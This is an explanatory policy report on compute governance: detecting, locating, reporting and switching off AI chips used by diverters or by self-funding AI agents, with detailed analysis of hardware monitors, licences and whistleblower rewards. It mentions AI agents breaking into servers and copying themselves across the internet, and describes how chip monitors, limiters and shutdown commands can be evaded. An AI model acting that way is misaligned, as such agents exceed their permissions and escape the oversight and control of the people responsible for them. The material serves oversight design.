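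A buyer check would have passed every chip involved, because OpenAI and the companies it rents capacity from are real businesses with real officers. The servers that the agents broke into also had a lawful owner. AgentKit would have traced all 700 attacking agents to the same backer. That might have helped Hugging Face find out whom to contact, but OpenAI had started the agents and could already have shut them down.

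Renewable licences would have given OpenAI more chances to intervene. With hourly licences, each chip running for all six days would have needed 144 renewals. But a person touching a security key to approve them would have had no reason to refuse any without knowing what the agents were doing.

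## Telling who or what is using a running chip

Anyone who approves a chip's licences would want to know what the chip is doing and for whom, but the arithmetic doesn't reveal either. When a language model produces its next word, the chip multiplies grids of numbers that make up the model by numbers that represent the text so far. In simplified form, each step is

$$y = Wx$$

where $W$ is part of the model and $x$ comes from the text. The text might be a student's question or an agent's own previous output. The chip does the same multiplication in both cases, so a complete record of its operations wouldn't separate them.

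Someone who could read the text might find clues, such as long stretches of program output with no human reply. But they would have to read everyone's conversations, and the clues would be weak, because people paste in program output and agents write fluent English. Detection therefore has to rely mostly on evidence from outside the computation.

### Five indirect signs

| Sign | What it can show | Innocent use that looks similar |
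|---|---|---|
| Location | A chip has left its registered address | An office move, a repair, or a resale that nobody recorded |
| Clustering | Chips registered to many people work as one system | A university cluster, or a data centre where small owners pool their chips |
| Workload type | Chips are training a model or running a finished one | Any AI company doing the same |
| Hours of use | A chip works day and night | Nearly every commercial AI chip |
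| Payment and account links | One source pays for many people's chips | An employer, a research grant or a family |

Hours of use are the weakest sign of who or what is using a chip, because owners have good reason to keep every chip busy. At September's rent of $3.28 an hour, an owner who leaves an H100 idle for 12 hours overnight forgoes about $39. Nonstop use does show that a chip is running while its holder is not working, since a 40-hour week covers only 24% of the hours in a week.

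Workload type is more informative, but mainly about a different danger, giant training runs. Chips that train a large model together exchange results at regular intervals, so their network traffic and power use rise and fall in step. A chatbot's load varies with its customers' daily activity. A regulator could use this difference to find a training run, but a self-funding agent mostly runs a finished model, so its chips would look like those of a small chatbot company.

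Clustering and payments are the most useful signs that chip owners are nominees. If 1,250 people each hold eight chips, the chips should normally be in many places. If all 10,000 are in one building and constantly exchange data, someone has brought them together. Payment records can then help show whether that person is a landlord, whom the owners pay, or an operator, who pays the owners.

None of these signs would reliably expose an agent running on ten chips at the location where one or two real people registered them.

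### Timing a chip's answers

An owner can also tamper with the software that reports what a chip is doing. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an outsider could measure a chip's activity without trusting the chip or its host computer. The outsider sends the chip a puzzle and times the answer. If the chip is busy with something else, the answer should come late.

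They tried four kinds of puzzle:

1. In a search puzzle, like those used in cryptocurrency mining, the chip tries inputs until a scrambling function gives a result below a target. If each try succeeds with probability $p$, the search takes $1/p$ tries on average, so the outsider can choose how hard the chip must work.
2. In a sequential puzzle, the chip squares a large number over and over. Each step needs the previous result, so extra processors can't speed up any one chain.
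3. In a matrix puzzle, the chip multiplies large grids of numbers on its tensor cores, the circuits that do most of the arithmetic in AI.
4. In a memory puzzle, the outsider first fills much of the chip's memory with random data. At an unpredictable moment, the outsider asks for a calculation that uses this data. If the owner has moved it elsewhere to make room for a model, the chip has to fetch it over a slower connection.

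The team ran the search and sequential puzzles on a T4, a small Nvidia data-centre chip from 2018, and the other two puzzles on an H100, while language models of different sizes ran on the same chips. Larger models delayed the search and matrix puzzles more. The sequential puzzle was sensitive to models that used the chip's ordinary cores instead of its tensor cores, so together the puzzles cover more kinds of work than any one does alone.

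The memory puzzle gave the clearest result. The team used 60 gigabytes of random data, and answers took more than 350 milliseconds longer when the data was outside the H100's own memory. A model with 72 billion parameters was too big to share that memory with the data, so it pushed some of the data out, and the delay revealed that the model was running.

The other three puzzles ran continuously, so they used noticeable extra power and memory, and the search and sequential puzzles also slowed the language models. The memory puzzle ran only at random moments within two-minute windows, so it used almost no extra power and barely slowed the models. But it would leave a customer only a quarter of a standard H100's 80 gigabytes of memory for their own work. That might be acceptable on a chip that is supposed to be idle, but hardly on one a customer is paying to use.

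Monfared and colleagues set no cut-off for calling a chip busy, so they have no rates of missed cases or false alarms. They call their measurements clues rather than proof, and leave open how owners would adapt. They also used tiny rounding differences to identify a chip's model, but these can't distinguish one H100 from another, so an idle H100 could respond in place of a busy one.

Even a perfect version would only measure how hard a chip is working. A regulator could use it to catch a holder who falsely claims a chip is in storage. It couldn't distinguish a chatbot serving a person from an agent, because the same model would delay the puzzles equally no matter who was prompting it.

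### Locating a chip by delay

Location is easier to measure than use. Foster's method of timing a chip's signed reply also works over longer distances, with a trusted server called a landmark. If the reply takes $t$ seconds and light travels at $c$ kilometres a second, the chip's distance $d$ from the landmark is limited by

$$d \leq \frac{ct}{2}$$

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the landmark, or about 1,000 if the signal went through optical fibre, where light is slower. Each landmark gives a circle around it, and the chip must be in the area where all the circles overlap.

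An owner can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive early, so a prompt reply can prove that the chip is near a landmark, but a late one doesn't prove that it is far away. Each millisecond of signing time or router delay adds as much as 150 kilometres to the limit on the chip's distance. A chip that is where it should be could fail the check on a congested network, so a late reply is a reason to try again before suspecting anyone. The method actually locates the chip's private key, so it works only if nobody can copy the key out of the chip.

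A rough location is enough for export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* reports that Foster wants to identify the country a chip is in. It cites two sources who say that Alphabet, Google's parent company, already tracks its own AI chips in a similar way. Independent experts told Reuters that Nvidia's chips already contain much of the necessary technology. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports mandatory location checks, says that working prototypes exist on the H100. Trade associations want proof that the technology works at a global scale before any law takes effect. The Fund reasonably calls this a Catch-22, since only a global deployment could provide that proof.

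In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool for customers who want to monitor their own chips. It tracks the chips' performance across data centres and could also indicate which country they are in. According to Newsroom America, Nvidia confirmed this but wouldn't discuss whether the technology could prevent smuggling. Someone diverting chips has no reason to use the tool.

Location checks would still miss a chip that stays at its registered address while a nominee's operator or a paying customer uses it remotely.

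### What the Chip Security Act would require

Eight members of Congress from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). A looser version of the bill passed its committee in the US House of Representatives by 42 votes to 0. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reported that by July 2026 supporters were trying to add it to the annual defence bill with two other chip measures, and that Beijing had condemned the move.

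The chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed the chip measures for the first time on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill, which includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The bill was not yet law when Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported, in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, that the House could vote on it that week.

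The details probably depend on how closely the final wording follows the version that a Michigan congressman offered in June. Under that version, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, the Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips designed for data centres. The mechanism would have to show reliably whether someone had illegally diverted a chip to a country under a US arms embargo, or to another country the department named. The department could choose among these:

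- regular audits or inventories at the approved site
- regular statements from a trusted company, usually one with American headquarters, that it still controls all of its chips
- location checks using a landmark server
- any other method that gives "significant confidence" that nobody has diverted the chip

The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current end user. This is the closest the amendment comes to the register of holders that a human-only key would need. However, the end user could be a company, and nobody would have to check for a responsible person. The final rules could require companies to report when a mechanism fails to confirm a chip's status, including when there is evidence of tampering.

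The amendment deliberately doesn't direct the department to require a kill switch, a mechanism that disables chips outside an approved area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It also doesn't direct the department to apply any of the rules to chips in the United States, where many of the largest data centres are. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill requiring licences to operate advanced GPUs.

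Rehman objects that the committee's version calls the audits "periodic", and a company that knows when inspectors are coming can move incriminating equipment first. Random or very short-notice visits would be much harder to prepare for. Unlike location checks, audits can cover sites that have no network connection.

### Checking declared work and finding the rest

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider what chips are doing as well as where they are. They focus mainly on treaties, under which each country would have to show its rivals that it was following the rules. They distinguish checking that a country's declared work follows the rules from making sure that it has no undeclared work.

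To check declared work, inspectors would confirm that models and their outputs came from the programs and data the operator reported. They could rerun a sample of the work on trusted chips and compare the results. They could then test whether a model met requirements such as passing a safety evaluation.

To find undeclared work, inspectors would have to account for the use of every known data centre and search for hidden ones. At a known site, they could estimate the total work done, $C$, from measurements such as power use, and subtract the declared jobs $D_i$:

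$$U = C - \sum_i D_i$$

A large remainder $U$ would need an explanation. If the estimate is accurate to within 2%, the work of 200 chips could go unnoticed in a data centre with 10,000, and that is far more than a self-funding agent may need. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

Under a human-only rule, the holder would in effect declare, "I am responsible for this work." Inspectors could rerun the work to confirm which program ran, but they could not verify who was responsible, because the output would be the same in any case. The search for undeclared work would help more, because it could reveal chips that nobody had registered, or chips that were computing when their holder said they were off.

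Baker and colleagues describe six ways to gather the evidence. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use outside devices that read network traffic or measure physical signals such as power. These technical methods have unsolved problems, and determined states could probably get around them today. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and intelligence work. They could be ready sooner, but they might miss a secret kept by a few loyal accomplices. Only these three can give direct evidence of who is in charge, because an employee may know that nobody in the company is really giving the orders.

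### Nvidia's limit on cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold processors that detected an unwanted workload and slowed down. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying large numbers of graphics cards that Nvidia wanted to sell to gamers. On 25 February, Nvidia launched the RTX 3060 with a limiter that detected signs of Ethereum mining and cut the card's mining speed by about half. In May, it extended the limiter to new versions of several faster cards.

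Ethereum mining was much easier to detect than an AI agent is. Miners all used one published algorithm, which read small pieces of a file of several gigabytes in random order, and few games do anything like that.

Nvidia said the chip, its firmware and the driver (the software that lets a computer use the card) performed a secure handshake to prevent anyone from removing the limiter. Less than three weeks after the launch, Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally disabled the limiter on the RTX 3060 in some set-ups. Without the limit, that card could make nearly 50 million mining guesses a second when tuned, compared with roughly 25 million with it.

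| Date | What happened | Mining speed as a share of an unrestricted card |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | The limiter launched on the RTX 3060 | About 50% |
| March 2021 | Nvidia's test driver disabled it on some RTX 3060s | About 100% |
| August 2021 | The mining program NBMiner partly bypassed it on later cards | About 70% |
| May 2022 | The mining company NiceHash fully bypassed it on most cards | About 100% |

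Miners had a strong incentive to defeat the limiter, since a faster card earned more money every day. In early 2022, hackers who had stolen data from Nvidia demanded that it remove the limiter. On the later cards, the limiter still worked at least partly for about a year. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, four months after the full bypass, so the temporary limit covered much of the period when Nvidia needed it.

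A limiter built entirely into silicon would have prevented the accident in March, because no driver could have turned it off. It might not have prevented the later bypasses, which mining programs achieved on ordinary cards. NiceHash didn't publish its method. If its program made mining look like permitted work, a detector in silicon could have missed it too, and Nvidia couldn't have updated that detector in cards it had already sold.

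Petrie's off-switch counts every operation, whatever its purpose, so disguising the work would not help anyone get around it. But someone has to decide who deserves a licence, and they would need evidence from outside the chip.

### Two innocent holders for every diverter

Even a seemingly accurate test would produce mostly false alarms if diversion were rare. Suppose one million people hold registered chips, and 1% of them, or 10,000 people, have diverted theirs. A test catches 95% of the diverters and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. It would flag

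$$10{,}000 \times 0.95 = 9{,}500 \text{ diverters}$$

$$990{,}000 \times 0.02 = 19{,}800 \text{ innocent holders}$$

Only about a third of the flags (9,500 of 29,300) would be correct. The test would wrongly flag a small share of innocent holders, but they outnumber diverters 99 to 1.

In general, if a share $b$ of holders divert their chips, the test catches a share $s$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the others, then the share of flags that are right is

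$$P = \frac{bs}{bs + (1-b)f}$$

If only 0.1% of holders were diverters, fewer than 5% of the flags would be right. With 1% diverters, 90% of the flags would be right only if the test flagged no more than about 0.1% of innocent holders.

A second test could greatly reduce false flags. If it were as accurate as the first and its mistakes were independent of the first's, 9,025 diverters and 396 innocent holders would fail both, so 96% of those flags would be correct. But in practice, the mistakes would often have a common cause. For example, a university that buys chips for its researchers and keeps them in one room could fail both a clustering test and a payment test.

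A chip that switched itself off whenever a test flagged it would therefore stop about two innocent holders for every diverter. If each innocent holder had one server with eight H100s, together they would lose computing worth about $520,000 an hour at September's rent. The shutdowns could still be worthwhile if stopping a diverter prevented more than about twice the harm that a shutdown does to an innocent holder. That seems plausible for an agent copying itself across the internet, but the diverters would also include people who lent a chip to a friend.

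Testing at every licence renewal would produce more false alarms. With hourly licences and independent tests, a 2% false-alarm rate would flag about 38% of innocent holders at least once within a day. If a flag automatically led to a penalty, people would be penalised mainly for renewing often.

People could investigate each flag before anyone stopped a chip, but this would take time. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the act would create work for ten more full-time employees at BIS, the export control bureau. If ten people each worked 1,800 hours a year, they would have about 37 minutes for each of the 29,300 flags. That might be enough to look at payment records, but not to visit a data centre. A regulator with so few staff would have to start with holders who had failed several unrelated tests or whom an insider had reported.

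Baker and colleagues also urge caution about any mechanism that can both detect a violation and punish it. They suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action, which would give an innocent holder some protection against a faulty test or deliberate misuse by a regulator.

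## Paying people to report diversion

Inspecting a flagged chip may not reveal who controls it, but the people who helped buy or move it often know. A bookkeeper sees whose money bought the chips, a driver knows where they went, and a nominee remembers who asked for a signature. In the alleged smuggling scheme that used a group chat, any member could have shown prosecutors the message warning a colleague not to mention China, which no measurement of a chip would have revealed.

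Evidence like that can also determine whether anyone is penalized. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, exporters face criminal penalties only if they break the rules wilfully. BIS, the export control bureau, is reportedly reluctant to impose even civil penalties without evidence that a company knew what it was doing. Unlike a late reply to a location check, an internal email might show what someone knew.

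Outsiders can also discover diversion too late. Lawfare describes an export violation by the chip manufacturer TSMC that was discovered only after the research firm TechInsights found that a Huawei AI chip appeared to come from TSMC. TSMC then reported the violation to the US authorities, but millions of chips had already gone to China. An insider who suspected the violation could have reported it earlier, though it isn't clear that any insider did suspect it.

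### From a tip to a payment

A reward scheme pays informants out of the penalties that their information produces. Someone sends in a tip, and the agency decides whether it is credible. If it is, investigators gather evidence, the agency imposes a fine, and the offender pays. Only then does the informant get a share. If $F$ is the fine, $c$ the fraction that the agency manages to collect and $a$ the informant's share, the reward is

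$$R = a\,c\,F$$

The U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* would create such a scheme for export violations, with $a$ between 10% and 30%. *Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, a press release from the bill's sponsor, Senator Mike Rounds, mentions reports of at least eight Chinese smuggling networks with deals of over $100 million each. If the government fined one of them $100 million and collected half, an informant could get between $5 million and $15 million.

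The Commerce Department, which runs BIS, would have 60 days to judge whether a report was credible and, if so, to open a formal investigation. Informants would get an update at least every 90 days. They wouldn't have to be American and could report anonymously, but the department could require a name before paying.

The bill generally rules out awards for what compliance staff and internal auditors learn through their work, although they are among the people best placed to spot forged paperwork. One exception would let them claim an award if 120 days had passed since they raised the problem inside the company.

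The bill follows the whistleblower programme of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, but differs from it in several ways:

| | Senate's chip bill | SEC programme |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest penalty that qualifies | No minimum | Over $1 million |
| Informant's share of the money collected | 10–30% | 10–30% |
| Must the agency pay an eligible informant? | No, it "may" pay | Yes |
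| Informants who took part in the violation | No stated reduction | SEC can reduce the award |
| People who waste the agency's time | Possible ban after several reports that weren't credible | Possible ban after three frivolous award claims |

The Senate passed the bill by unanimous consent on 20 May 2026. In the latest action listed in wtfvote.us' *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, the House was holding it at the desk, which keeps it available for a vote without sending it to a committee. A House committee had approved a similar bill by 43 votes to 1 in April, according to the same site. The measure could have become law as part of the annual defence bill, but it isn't among the three export-control bills that The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) names in the House's final text.

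FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime unit, already rewards tips about money laundering and sanctions violations, and it can add to an award when the same tip leads to a related export-control case. Someone who exposes a smuggler's payments might qualify, but someone who reports only an export violation probably wouldn't.

Neither scheme would reward people for reporting a breach of a human-only rule. If a nominee in Ohio bought chips for an AI agent running in Texas, nothing would cross a national border. A government would first have to make the arrangement illegal and then offer a reward for reporting it.

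### The securities regulator's record

IAPS's *Issue Brief* credits the SEC's programme with helping to generate over $6 billion in penalties in the past decade, and predicts that a version at BIS would pay for itself. The SEC would presumably have won some of those cases without informants, so the programme accounts for only part of that total.

Most tips don't lead to an award. The SEC's *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) reports about 27,000 tips, about 12,000 of them from two people. The same two had sent over 14,000 the year before. Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, puts that year's total at about 24,980. Tips from everyone else therefore rose by more than a third, from under 11,000 to about 15,000.

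In fiscal year 2025, the SEC awarded just over $60 million to 48 people and turned down 275. It can refuse a claim because the information wasn't original, its staff never used it, or the claimant came forward only after an official had asked. In fiscal year 2024, it awarded over $255 million to 47 people, according to its *Annual Report to Congress for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024). Phillips & Cohen note that two of them shared about $98 million, so a few large cases can make up much of a year's total.

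Campaigners quoted in Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments* warn that award denials will discourage people from speaking up. This is plausible, but the number of tips rose and the number of people who won awards hardly changed.

Successful informants may also wait a long time for their money. The SEC's fund paid out about $170 million in the 2025 fiscal year, far more than the SEC awarded that year, so over $100 million of this must have been for earlier awards. In one case, the SEC granted an award to an informant who had identified key witnesses and documents and saved investigators a lot of time, but it paid nothing because it hadn't yet collected anything from the offender.

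The Justice Department seems to regard slow payment as a problem. Its new whistleblower programme for fraud in healthcare and government programmes aims to pay a large part of each reward much sooner (Viviani, 2026, *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says*). A chip scheme would have even more reason to pay quickly, because a nominee who informs gives up a regular payment immediately.

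### What a nominee would weigh

Suppose a nominee would lose payments worth $L$ by informing, expects punishment worth $D$ for their own part, and expects retaliation worth $K$. If $p$ is the chance of receiving the reward $R$, informing pays when

$$pR > L + D + K$$

The SEC's figures give a rough idea of $p$. In 2025 the SEC gave awards to 48 people, about 15% of those whose claims it decided. Everyone in that group had already claimed a share of a successful case, so 15% is optimistic for someone who has only just sent a tip. Dividing 48 by the year's roughly 15,000 ordinary tips gives 0.3%, which is probably too pessimistic for someone with first-hand evidence.

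A nominee would rarely gain by reporting only their own chip. By the earlier estimate, someone who holds one $30,000 chip would earn $1,820 from the operator over five years. If the government collects a fine equal to the chip's price, the award is between $3,000 and $9,000. A 15% chance of getting it is worth between $450 and $1,350, which is less than the payments they would lose.

If the same nominee can expose a ring with 1,000 chips, a fine at the same rate is $30 million, and the smallest award is $3 million. A 15% chance of that award is worth $450,000, and a 0.3% chance is worth $9,000. Larger fines would raise the awards further. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* reports that penalties for export violations are rising and that pending bills could raise them again.

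The Senate bill's award clause covers only fines, so someone whose tip led only to a seizure might get nothing. That could happen with a self-funding AI agent, because it isn't a legal person that a court could fine, and the people it hired may have no money. A human-only scheme could instead pay a share of what the seized chips fetch when the government resells them to verified buyers. If the agent's ten chips sold for $300,000, a 10% share would be $30,000.

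Retaliation is harder to put a price on. Under the Senate bill, an employee punished for reporting could sue for their job back, double back pay and legal costs. A nominee may have no job to lose, and may be more afraid that the operator might harm their family. The bill requires officials to keep informants' identities confidential, but officials may have to reveal those identities to a defendant in a public proceeding.

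### Immunity for the first to report

Fear of punishment can keep a nominee silent even when the reward is large, because reporting the diversion means admitting their own part in it. A government could remove this obstacle by promising immunity to the first member of a ring who comes forward, as competition authorities do with cartels, groups of companies that secretly fix prices.

Immunity also makes silence riskier. If somebody else reports first with probability $r$, a nominee who stays silent faces an expected punishment of $rD$. A nominee who goes first avoids it, so informing now pays when

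$$pR + rD > L + K$$

The threat of punishment discourages people involved in diversion from reporting it, because confessing makes punishment certain while staying silent only risks it. If reporting earns them immunity, the same threat encourages them to report quickly, since they risk punishment until they do.

The reward would also encourage nominees to report alone. Under the Senate bill, people who submit a report together split the award equally. If 1,000 nominees jointly exposed their own ring and won $3 million, they would get $3,000 each, while a nominee who reported alone could get the full $3 million.

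The Senate bill has no immunity clause, however. It also bars awards for information that someone obtained by committing a crime, which might exclude a nominee who learned about a ring by signing a false declaration. The SEC usually pays participants in the wrongdoing less, and it reduced four awards for this reason in 2025. Prosecutors can offer individual deals, but a nominee can't count on one when deciding whether to call them.

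A promise of immunity would have to exclude the organisers. Otherwise an organiser could run a ring for years, keep the profits, and report it just before somebody else did.

### The chance that everyone stays silent

The value of going first depends on how likely the others are to talk. If $n$ people know about a diversion, and each independently reports it with probability $q$ in a given year, the chance that nobody does is

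$$S = (1-q)^n$$

Nobody has measured $q$ for chip nominees. With $q = 0.5\%$, or one person in 200 each year, the results are:

| People who know | Example | Silent for one year | Silent for five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | An agent with ten chips, at eight chips per person | 99.0% | 95.1% |
| 5 | The managers of a small company | 97.5% | 88.2% |
| 100 | 10,000 chips, at 100 per person | 60.6% | 8.2% |
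| 1,000 | 1,000 chips, at one per person | 0.7% | Almost 0 |

A group needs about 138 people before the chance of a report within a year reaches 50%. Rewards are therefore a serious threat to a large ring of nominees, but not to a company that registers its chips through a few loyal officers.

Immunity follows the same pattern. If punishment would cost a nominee the equivalent of $50,000, a member of the ring of 1,000 faces an expected loss of almost $50,000 from someone else reporting first. For one of the five managers, there is a 2% chance that one of the other four reports within the year, so the expected loss is about $1,000.

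The low figures for large rings depend heavily on the doubtful assumption that members decide independently whether to report. An operator may recruit from one village or one employer, where people share loyalties and fears. Suppose nine rings in ten are so close-knit that nobody ever reports, and in the tenth each member has a 5% chance of reporting each year. The average chance per person is still 0.5%, but a ring of 1,000 now has about a 90% chance of staying silent for a year, instead of 0.7%. For a ring of five, the chance rises only from 97.5% to 97.7%.

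Researchers found almost no complaints or lawsuits from Idena's hired participants, which gives some reason to doubt that people would report diversion even if paid. But nobody was offering those participants a reward for reporting, and they probably weren't breaking any law.

Connections between nominees can also help investigators, because one arrest, or one news report of a million-dollar award, could prompt many people to go to the authorities in the same week.

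Many nominees may not know they have anything to report. Someone who believes they signed up for a rebate won't report a diversion, and a recruiter has every reason to tell them as little as possible. If only a tenth of a ring of 1,000 understand the arrangement, the ring's chance of staying silent for a year rises from 0.7% to 60.6%, the same as for a ring of 100. Those who do understand may know only the recruiter, so they might expose only a few dozen chips.

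A regulator could reduce this ignorance cheaply. The Senate bill would require the Commerce Department to publicise its reward programme. Under a human-only scheme, the regulator could also send every registered holder a regular list of the chips in their name, with a description of the reward. A nominee who thought they had signed up for a rebate would then learn that they were answerable for a $30,000 chip. A nominee who never reports anything could still help an investigator by admitting that they have never seen the chip.

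### False reports and manufactured violations

A reward attracts people who have nothing to report, and a reporting portal attracts people with a grudge. If a chip scheme received 15,000 tips a year, ten full-time reviewers working 1,800 hours each would have 72 minutes per tip. The two people who sent the SEC 12,000 tips would have taken up most of those reviewers' time.

The Senate bill would require informants who want an award to submit their information under penalty of perjury. Anyone who knowingly lied would also lose protection against retaliation, and the department could ban people who repeatedly sent reports that weren't credible. The SEC barred five people in 2025 for frivolous award claims.

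These measures work best against people who want money. A company that wants to disrupt a competitor can report it anonymously and never claim the award. The perjury rule wouldn't apply then, and officials might not realise that the same person had sent the last ten reports. So a regulator shouldn't switch off a chip on a tip alone. It should first look for supporting evidence in payment records or location checks, which the sender of a false report can't easily fake.

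Informants may also delay reporting. If the reward is a share of the fine, it can grow with the violation, so someone who knows about ten diverted chips might wait until there are a hundred. The SEC reduced eight awards in 2025 for unreasonable delay, and the Senate bill lists timeliness among the factors that determine an award's size. Immunity for the first to report would also discourage delay, at least in a large diversion ring.

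An informant might recruit nominees, help them break the rules and then report them to collect the award. This would lose money if the informant had to pay the fine, because even the largest award would be only 30% of the money collected. It could be profitable if the fine fell on others, such as nominees who thought the arrangement was legal. A fixed bounty would be easier to exploit. If the government paid $1,000 for each nominee exposed, an informant who recruited them for $30 each would make $970 per nominee.

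Paying a percentage of the money collected therefore gives some protection, but a scheme should also exclude anyone who proposed, organised or financed the violation from awards. The Senate bill's bar on information obtained through crime might often do this, but an explicit rule would be clearer and could still let an ordinary nominee claim an award.

Entrapment is a related danger. An undercover investigator, or an informant working for one, might pressure someone into lending a key they would otherwise never have lent. In US law, entrapment is a defence only when the government or someone acting for it induced the crime, so a person tempted by a private reward-seeker acting independently could still go to prison. Investigators could require informants to get approval before offering anyone a deal and to record the conversations, and could refuse to pay for violations the informant suggested.

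### Diversion without a witness

If software arranges everything, $n$ is zero, and the chance of silence is 100% whatever the reward. An AI agent that earns its own money and rents its own chips needs no human nominee who might report it. Running a thousand copies of the agent adds nobody who could claim an award.

A government can still pay outsiders to look for such cases. The Senate bill counts a whistleblower's own analysis as original information, so an informant wouldn't need to be an insider. An independent researcher who noticed that one wallet was paying for servers in many people's names could qualify, if there were an offender to fine. TechInsights found the Huawei chip through this kind of outside analysis.

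The owner of the rented chips often has the best access to the evidence, but has a reason not to look. Ten H100s bring in about $287,000 a year at September's rent, and reporting the customer would end that income. If the customer is an agent with no legal owner, there would be no fine from which to pay a reward. Seizing the chips wouldn't fund one either, since they belong to the person reporting. For these owners, a legal duty to report suspicious customers, with a penalty for ignoring obvious signs, would probably work better than a reward. Banks already have a similar duty to report suspicious payments.

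## Switching off diverted chips

Confirming that someone has diverted a chip doesn't stop it from running. If the operator is only renting it, the cloud provider can suspend the account. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, a review of 20 proposed controls, rates this as ready to use today. A chip that the diverter physically holds, perhaps in a building nobody can find, is much harder to stop. There are four main proposals:

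| Response | Does it work if the holder cuts the network? | How fast does it act? | Can it be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote command | No | Probably within seconds of arriving | Yes, by a second command |
| Refusing to renew a usage licence | Yes | When the current allowance runs out | Yes, by a new licence |
| Slowing the chip | Only if an expired licence or an on-chip detector triggers it | Microseconds after the trigger, in simulation | Yes |
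| Self-disabling after tampering | Yes | Probably within milliseconds | No |

A remote shutdown command is the easiest method to defeat. A self-funding agent needs a connection to earn money, but whoever runs its network could block the command and let the agent's other traffic through. One way around this is to have the chip stop working when expected messages don't arrive. Ansari describes a proposal called region locking, in which a chip disables itself if it can't verify its location.

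Refusing to renew a chip's licence works the same way, and nobody has to physically locate the chip first. The authoriser only needs to know which chip to refuse.

### How long a refused chip keeps running

A refused chip keeps working until its allowance runs out. If the authoriser decides at a random moment, half of a licence of length $L$ is left on average. Adding the time $d$ it takes to notice the diversion and the time $i$ it takes to investigate, the total delay is

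$$T = d + i + \frac{L}{2}$$

Suppose it takes 30 days to notice that a chip has been diverted and five more to investigate. The chip then runs for about 35 days with hourly licences, 35.5 with daily ones, 38.5 with weekly ones and 126 with six-month ones. Replacing six-month licences with weekly ones shortens that time by almost three months, but going from daily to hourly shortens it by only half a day and requires 24 times as many touches of a security key.

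Short licences matter more when an agent is copying itself. If its copies double every day, an extra 3.5 days multiplies their number by about 11 ($2^{3.5}$).

These figures assume that the holder has no spare licences. In the firmware design from Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), a chip would ideally store several licences so that a late delivery didn't interrupt its work. The licences stay in memory when the power is off, so a thief could unplug the chip, move it and use them up. But in the security-block design, the allowance returns to zero at every start-up.

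If a licence allows a set number of clock cycles (the chip's basic time steps), an operator could also leave the chip idle and save up licences to use later. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests requiring usage reports to reduce this risk.

### Slowing language models

A chip could slow down instead of stopping when its licence expires. Ansari describes a scheme from the research organisation RAND in which it would drop to 1% of its normal performance. Intel already sells something similar. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, customers of Intel On Demand buy licences to unlock certain functions of a chip.

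In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, published in July, Ma and Forzani (2026) and two Princeton colleagues propose slowing a chip's memory instead of its arithmetic. They wanted a milder response than a full shutdown for cases where nobody is sure that an AI system is dangerous.

A language model works in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and uses the same data many times. In decode, it writes the answer piece by piece and spends much of its time waiting for data. Ma and Forzani's team chose four controls, three that act on the L2 cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares, and one that acts on the small memory inside each core.

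| Control | What it does at its strongest setting | Speed lost in prefill | Speed lost in decode | Added flip-flops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | Lets new data into only 2 of the cache's 16 sections | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache delay | Makes the cache take eight times as long to respond | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Cache bandwidth | Lets the cache reply one-eighth as often | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
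| Core memory access | Opens 4 memory banks at a time instead of 32 | 63% | 17% | None |

A flip-flop is a circuit that stores one bit, so even 10,680 of them are negligible on a chip with tens of billions of transistors. Each control mainly affects one phase, so a regulator who wanted to slow both reading and writing would need at least two. Most pairs of controls slow the chip less than their separate effects combined, because once one bottleneck limits the chip, the other adds less delay.

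The controls change setting in a single clock cycle, but prefill performance then takes between about 5,000 and 80,000 cycles to settle. Changes to cache size take the longest because old data has to leave the cache first. On an Nvidia A100 running at 1,410 megahertz, 80,000 cycles take about 57 microseconds. The paper gives 50 milliseconds, apparently by mistake.

All of these results come from a simulated A100, since nobody has built the controls into a chip. In the simulation, six ordinary programs, including graphics and scientific computing, mostly slowed much less than the language models, though one physics program was a partial exception. But disabling whole cores slowed nearly everything. If real chips behave the same way, a regulator could slow an AI agent without slowing other work on the same chip as much.

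Slowing a chip could also bankrupt a self-funding agent. Suppose its income is proportional to its output, and the chip runs at a share $s$ of full speed while the rent stays the same. The agent can pay its way only if

$$s\,\mathbb{E}[R] \geq C_{\text{op}}$$

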